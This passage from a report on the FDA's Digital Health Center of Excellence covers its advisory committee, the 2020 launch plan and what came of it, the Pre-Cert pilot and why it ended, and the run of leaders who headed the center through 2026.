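In October 2023 the FDA announced the Digital Health Advisory Committee, which could give the policy advice that the network could not. The committee advises the commissioner on subjects including "Agency policies and regulations", according to FDA's *Advisory Committee; Digital Health Committee; Establishment* (2023). It can also warn of unintended consequences from policies the FDA has proposed or adopted.

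Jeff Shuren, then CDRH's director, said the Digital Health Advisory Committee was "not just for us, it's for the entire agency" (RAPS, *FDA launches Digital Health Advisory Committee to address cross-cutting issues*, 2023). The committee would take up issues that affected several FDA centers, while other panels would keep handling questions about individual digital devices.

| | Network of Digital Health Experts | Digital Health Advisory Committee |
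|---|---|---|
| Who receives the advice | FDA staff | The FDA commissioner |
| Type of advice | One person's scientific views | Group recommendations, including on policy |
| Setting | A private call | Usually a public meeting |
| Names of members | Not published | Published |
| Conflicts of interest | The expert discloses them and can still take part | The member steps aside unless the FDA makes an exception |

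The committee could discuss, for instance, how many false alarms the FDA should accept from wristbands sold to healthy people, while a pool member could only help a reviewer work out how many false alarms occurred. The FDA would make the decision in both cases.

The committee is much easier for outsiders to follow. The FDA's *Roster of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* lists nine members with their employers, expertise and terms. The *Charter of the Digital Health Advisory Committee*, dated 24 October 2025, generally bars employees of FDA-regulated companies from membership. The agency invited written public comments for the November 2025 meeting, according to *Digital Health Advisory Committee; Notice of Meeting; Establishment of a Public Docket* (2025).

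But the committee is too slow to help a reviewer with a question about one application. Fierce Healthcare's *FDA releases roster of digital health advisory committee* reported that the FDA scheduled the first meeting, on generative AI in medical devices, for November 2024, more than a year after announcing the committee. The November 2025 meeting was about mental health devices that use generative AI.

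The committee's public role also depends on how the FDA chooses to use it. The 2023 notice called for nine voting members, but the 2025 charter requires only two and does not oblige the FDA to hold annual meetings.

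## How much of the launch plan was carried out?

The FDA carried out many of the early tasks it set for the center in 2020, but not the most ambitious one, a new way of regulating medical software. On its page about the center, the FDA divided the work into three phases:

| Phase | Main tasks | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Raise awareness (fall 2020) | Hold listening sessions, develop resources for FDA staff, begin measuring outcomes | The FDA held two listening sessions. Its February 2022 progress report contains no outcome measurements. |
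| Build partnerships (winter 2020 to winter 2021) | Find partners for policy and research, develop resources for outsiders, create a community of practice, assemble advisory groups | The center worked with several outside groups, and an agency-wide advisory board existed by November 2021. The progress report does not mention a community of practice. |
| Build capacity (winter 2021 onward) | Continue partnerships, update and implement the regulatory framework, harmonize with other regulators | The FDA issued joint principles with Canada and the UK. It ended Pre-Cert in September 2022. |

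The schedule was loose. "Winter 2021" could mean January or December 2021, and the FDA (2021) showed in slides for a January 2021 meeting that the partnership phase ran only through fall and winter 2020.

A community of practice is usually a standing group of people who do similar work in different offices and share what they learn. The closest match in the progress report is a "collaborative community" on digital health measurement, which announced its first two projects in July 2021. But it differs in who runs it. CDRH director Jeff Shuren said at the FDA's October 2020 session that outside organizations lead such communities and the government is "just a member".

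### The two listening sessions

The FDA held the sessions online on 19 October and 12 November 2020. The October panel represented device makers, consumer technology companies, developers of digital therapeutics, patients and investors. In November, Patel heard from doctors, researchers and the drug industry. He asked both panels how the center should work with them and whether it had the right goals.

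Most speakers wanted clearer rules. Rene Quashie of the Consumer Technology Association said that many technology companies misunderstood the FDA, and suggested a call every couple of months to educate them. Bill Evans of the investment firm Rock Health said startups wanted to know exactly what standards Pre-Cert would apply, and whether a quality certificate they already held would count. At the FDA's November session, Nilay Shah of the Mayo Clinic discussed the algorithms that hospitals build for their own patient records. An algorithm trained on one hospital's patients might not work on another's, and Shah wanted a process for making sure such tools were safe.

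Several people also asked about payment. FDA authorization lets a company sell a device but does not require Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people, to pay for it. Patel said in November that he had heard this concern "very loud and clear", although payment was outside the FDA's control.

Bradley Merrill Thompson, a device lawyer, told MedTech Dive after the first session that he was disappointed the FDA had not committed to anything concrete. He pointed to guidance on "change control plans" for AI, which he considered the cornerstone of any new approach. CDRH had just put that guidance on its lower-priority list for the coming year.

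### What the center did in its first year

In January 2021 the FDA published a five-part action plan for medical software based on AI and machine learning. The agency would develop rules for algorithms that change after release, encourage good machine learning practice, make AI devices more transparent to users, support research on bias and reliability, and support pilots for monitoring devices in everyday use.

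The center worked on several of these during 2021, according to the FDA's progress report of 4 February 2022, *Digital Health Center of Excellence Updates from CDRH*. It held a public workshop on transparency on 14 October. On 27 October the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines and devices regulator issued ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. One is that developers should keep test data separate from training data. The principles are not binding, but a company selling in all three countries could expect the regulators to start from the same ideas. The center also made progress on seven research projects on AI, virtual and augmented reality, and how devices perform in everyday use.

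On 21 September 2021, a day before its first anniversary, the center released a public list of devices that use AI and machine learning. The list combined products authorized through 510(k), De Novo and PMA review, so a hospital considering an AI program for reading scans could look it up in one place.

The FDA also published two draft guidances late that year. The first, on 3 November, covered what a company should submit when a device includes software. This was the draft the FDA had promised device makers under MDUFA IV, and it came just over two years late. The second, on 22 December, covered the use of digital technology to collect data remotely in clinical trials, a subject that mattered to drug companies as well as device makers.

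The center answered more than 700 outside inquiries in 2021, which the FDA described as nearly 40% more than in 2018. That is hard to reconcile with Booz Allen's count for fiscal 2018, since a 40% increase on that count would be about 830. Booz Allen's count had also risen by nearly a third by fiscal 2020, before the center had done much. The FDA may have used calendar years or a different definition of an inquiry. Either way, the published figures do not show whether demand rose after the launch.

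Even a reliable count would only measure how busy the center was. To find out whether it made reviews faster, the FDA would have to compare review times for digital devices before and after the launch, and check whether times for other devices changed too. It could test consistency by giving the same sample application to two review offices and comparing the questions they ask. It could assess safety by tracking recalls and injuries involving digital devices, allowing for the growing number in use. The progress report contains none of this evidence. Booz Allen had found that digital submissions took about as long as others, but it mostly studied years before the center existed.

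The rules for updating algorithms took longer. A company can include a change control plan in its original application, describing future changes and how it will test them. For example, the maker of a program that detects skin cancer might plan to retrain it twice a year on new images and release each version only if it beats the old one on a fixed set of test cases. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without filing again.

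Congress wrote such plans into device law in December 2022. The FDA drafted guidance on them in 2023 and finalized guidance on changes to AI-enabled devices in 2024, as MedTech Dive reported. The final guidance came four years after Thompson complained about its low priority, but it is the clearest case of the center's work leading to a practical change for developers. A company that can predict significant improvements to its algorithm no longer has to either freeze the algorithm or file again for each improvement.

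### How Pre-Cert was meant to work

Pre-Cert was the FDA's larger attempt to fit regulation to software, and the main test of the "reimagined" framework it had listed among the center's outcomes. The FDA would assess a company's way of working once, instead of examining the same development practices again with every product. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* summarizes the design, which had four parts:

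1. **Excellence appraisal.** The FDA would examine whether the company had a strong record of building, testing and maintaining software.
2. **Review determination.** The FDA and the company would work out whether a particular product needed premarket review.
3. **Streamlined review.** If it did, the FDA would examine the product but skip what it had already learned from the appraisal.
4. **Real-world performance.** The company would collect data after release to confirm that the product remained safe and effective.

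Suppose a company makes an app that adjusts asthma treatment. In an ordinary review, it submits documents on how it writes code, tracks bugs and tests updates, along with evidence that the app works. A precertified company would not have to resubmit most of the documents about its methods. The FDA could focus on whether the app gives patients the right advice, and the company would then report problems and results from actual use.

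The FDA chose nine companies for the pilot in September 2017: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. They ranged in size from Apple to Tidepool, a small nonprofit working on diabetes software. Nine was the most the FDA could enroll without approval from the White House budget office, which agencies generally need before collecting the same information from ten or more parties.

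In 2019 the FDA began testing whether the new process would lead to the same decisions as the old one. It started with applications it had already decided, having reviewers work from a shortened package and comparing their conclusions with those of a conventional review. In July the agency announced that the results supported streamlined review, according to *FDA Validates Streamlined Review of SaMD Under PreCert Pilot* (Mulero, 2019). It also planned tests on new products, but every application still went through the usual process, so a mistake in the experiment could not put an unsafe product on the market.

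The agency was more cautious by September 2020, just before it launched the center. *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020), an FDA progress report, describes mock appraisals that began as three- or four-day visits to companies. During the pandemic, the agency tried collecting much of the evidence remotely beforehand, and this appeared to work. Streamlined review was harder because reviewers varied in how much of the missing software information they needed to reach a result comparable to a normal review.

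The companies also had plenty of data on how people used their products and how quickly staff fixed faults, but the FDA had trouble finding measures of whether patients' health improved. A company can easily count how often people open an asthma app, but showing that the app prevented an attack is much harder because the company would need to know what would have happened without it. Three years into the pilot, the FDA had built and tested only four of the twelve parts of its plan for appraisals.

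In 2021 the center brought in a federally funded research center run by MITRE, a nonprofit that does engineering work for the government, to help model the appraisal process. The February 2022 progress report described this work as ongoing and gave no sign that the pilot was about to end.

### Why the FDA ended the pilot

The FDA closed Pre-Cert in September 2022. *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), its final report, called the approach "not practical to implement under our current statutory and regulatory authorities". Part of the problem was the small sample. The pilot had only nine companies, and few devices qualified for the formal trial because the FDA limited it to products eligible for De Novo review.

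The FDA also could not test the new rules only on volunteers in De Novo review, because when it authorizes a product this way, it sets requirements for later products of the same type. If the first asthma app came from a pilot company and had to meet special Pre-Cert requirements, an equivalent app from a company outside the pilot would have to meet them too.

The agency also could not demand information that the law did not already require. The pilot companies volunteered a great deal, but in such different forms that the FDA struggled to turn it into a repeatable method. It collected 250 possible measures of performance and sorted them into nine categories, including complaints, defects, security and "rollbacks", in which a company withdraws an update. A company that reports many defects may write poor code, or it may look harder for faults than its competitors do.

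Some of the trouble came from the FDA's decision to begin the appraisals without fixed criteria, which it made to avoid settling the design too early. The results were too general to support decisions about products.

The FDA also found that appraising a company could not replace checking each product's clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. For example, a careful company can still make a skin cancer program that works poorly on dark skin if its test images came mostly from people with light skin. The agency was not even ready to say which low-risk devices could rely on an appraisal alone. So although the FDA concluded that a new model would require legislation, a new law alone would not have made the original idea work. In its final report, the FDA instead described a system in which appraisals shorten product reviews and eliminate some of them, alongside the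 existing routes to market.

A few months earlier, after leaving the agency, Patel said in an interview with Al-Faruque (2022), *Outgoing CDRH digital health chief*, that the FDA had known from the start that "we would not be able to do it within our current authorities". He said the plan was to go as far as existing law allowed and hope to develop the program from there. He wanted Congress to let the FDA rely on company appraisals, require companies to report what they learned from actual use, and oversee products continuously.

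The record partly supports him. The September 2020 roadmap included a step to identify the statutory authority the FDA would need. However, according to the final report, the 2019 documents included a plan to run the eventual program, not just the pilot, under existing powers. The FDA seems to have known that the full version needed Congress to act, while hoping that a smaller version might not.

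According to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot*, Thompson thought the agency had wanted a manufacturing-quality regulation "on steroids" for digital health, and more power to demand data on products already on the market. His reading fits the pilot's design, which offered companies less review before a sale in return for much more scrutiny of how they worked.

A newer pilot called TEMPO brings back one part of that exchange. Reuter (2026) reported in July, in *FDA names Dexcom as first participant in digital health pilot*, that devices in the pilot are exempt from certain premarket requirements while their makers collect real-world data through Medicare. TEMPO also connects the FDA's work with Medicare, as speakers at the listening sessions had asked.

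### Six leaders in four years

Patel left the director's post in February 2022 for a new CDRH role in global digital health strategy, and on 30 April he announced he was leaving the FDA. He told Al-Faruque that he felt "the mission was accomplished", although the agency had not yet given up on Pre-Cert.

Brendan O'Leary became acting director, as Citeline's *QA Meet DHCOE Acting Chief Brendan OLeary FDAs New Digital Health Guru* reported. Troy Tazbaz, a former executive at the software company Oracle, then led the center for about two years, until January 2025. He oversaw the guidance on change control plans and the first meeting of the Digital Health Advisory Committee.

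Early in 2025, government layoffs cost CDRH many of its AI and digital health staff, though the exact number was unclear, according to Citeline's *Weekend US FDA Layoffs Cost Device Center Many AI And Digital Health*. Sonja Fulmer, who had taken over the center from Tazbaz, left for the Mayo Clinic that summer. Jessica Paulsen, the acting deputy director, then led the center until December. That month, Aguilar (2025) reported in *Key digital and device leaders depart FDA*, a newsletter from the health news outlet STAT, that Paulsen was leaving after 15 years at the agency.

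Aguilar also reported that Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain implant company, had hired the head of the FDA office that regulates it. The center depends on review offices like that one to seek and use its advice, so losing staff there affects the center's work too. Thompson had worried in 2017 that companies would hire away the experts the FDA trained. By 2025 that was a reasonable concern about the agency's senior officials, but the government itself had caused the losses from layoffs.

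Rick Abramson, a radiologist who had been chief medical officer of an AI company, became director in February 2026. The FDA made no public announcement at first and confirmed the appointment only on background, according to Radiology Business' *FDA picks radiologist to fill key AI-related role*. Abramson had joined the commissioner's office as a consultant in June 2025. In January 2026, the FDA had announced a policy that would let more digital health products reach the market without premarket review.

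The center still existed in late November 2026, and its policy work continued. The FDA issued a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August and planned to finalize its broader guidance on AI-enabled devices over the following year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The FDA's page for the center still listed all six outcomes from 2020, including the "reimagined" regulatory framework.

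Scott Gottlieb, who proposed the center as commissioner, has since asked Congress for a narrower change: a separate legal framework for AI models that academic medical centers develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. At the second listening session in 2020, Shah asked Patel how the FDA would handle hospital-built algorithms.
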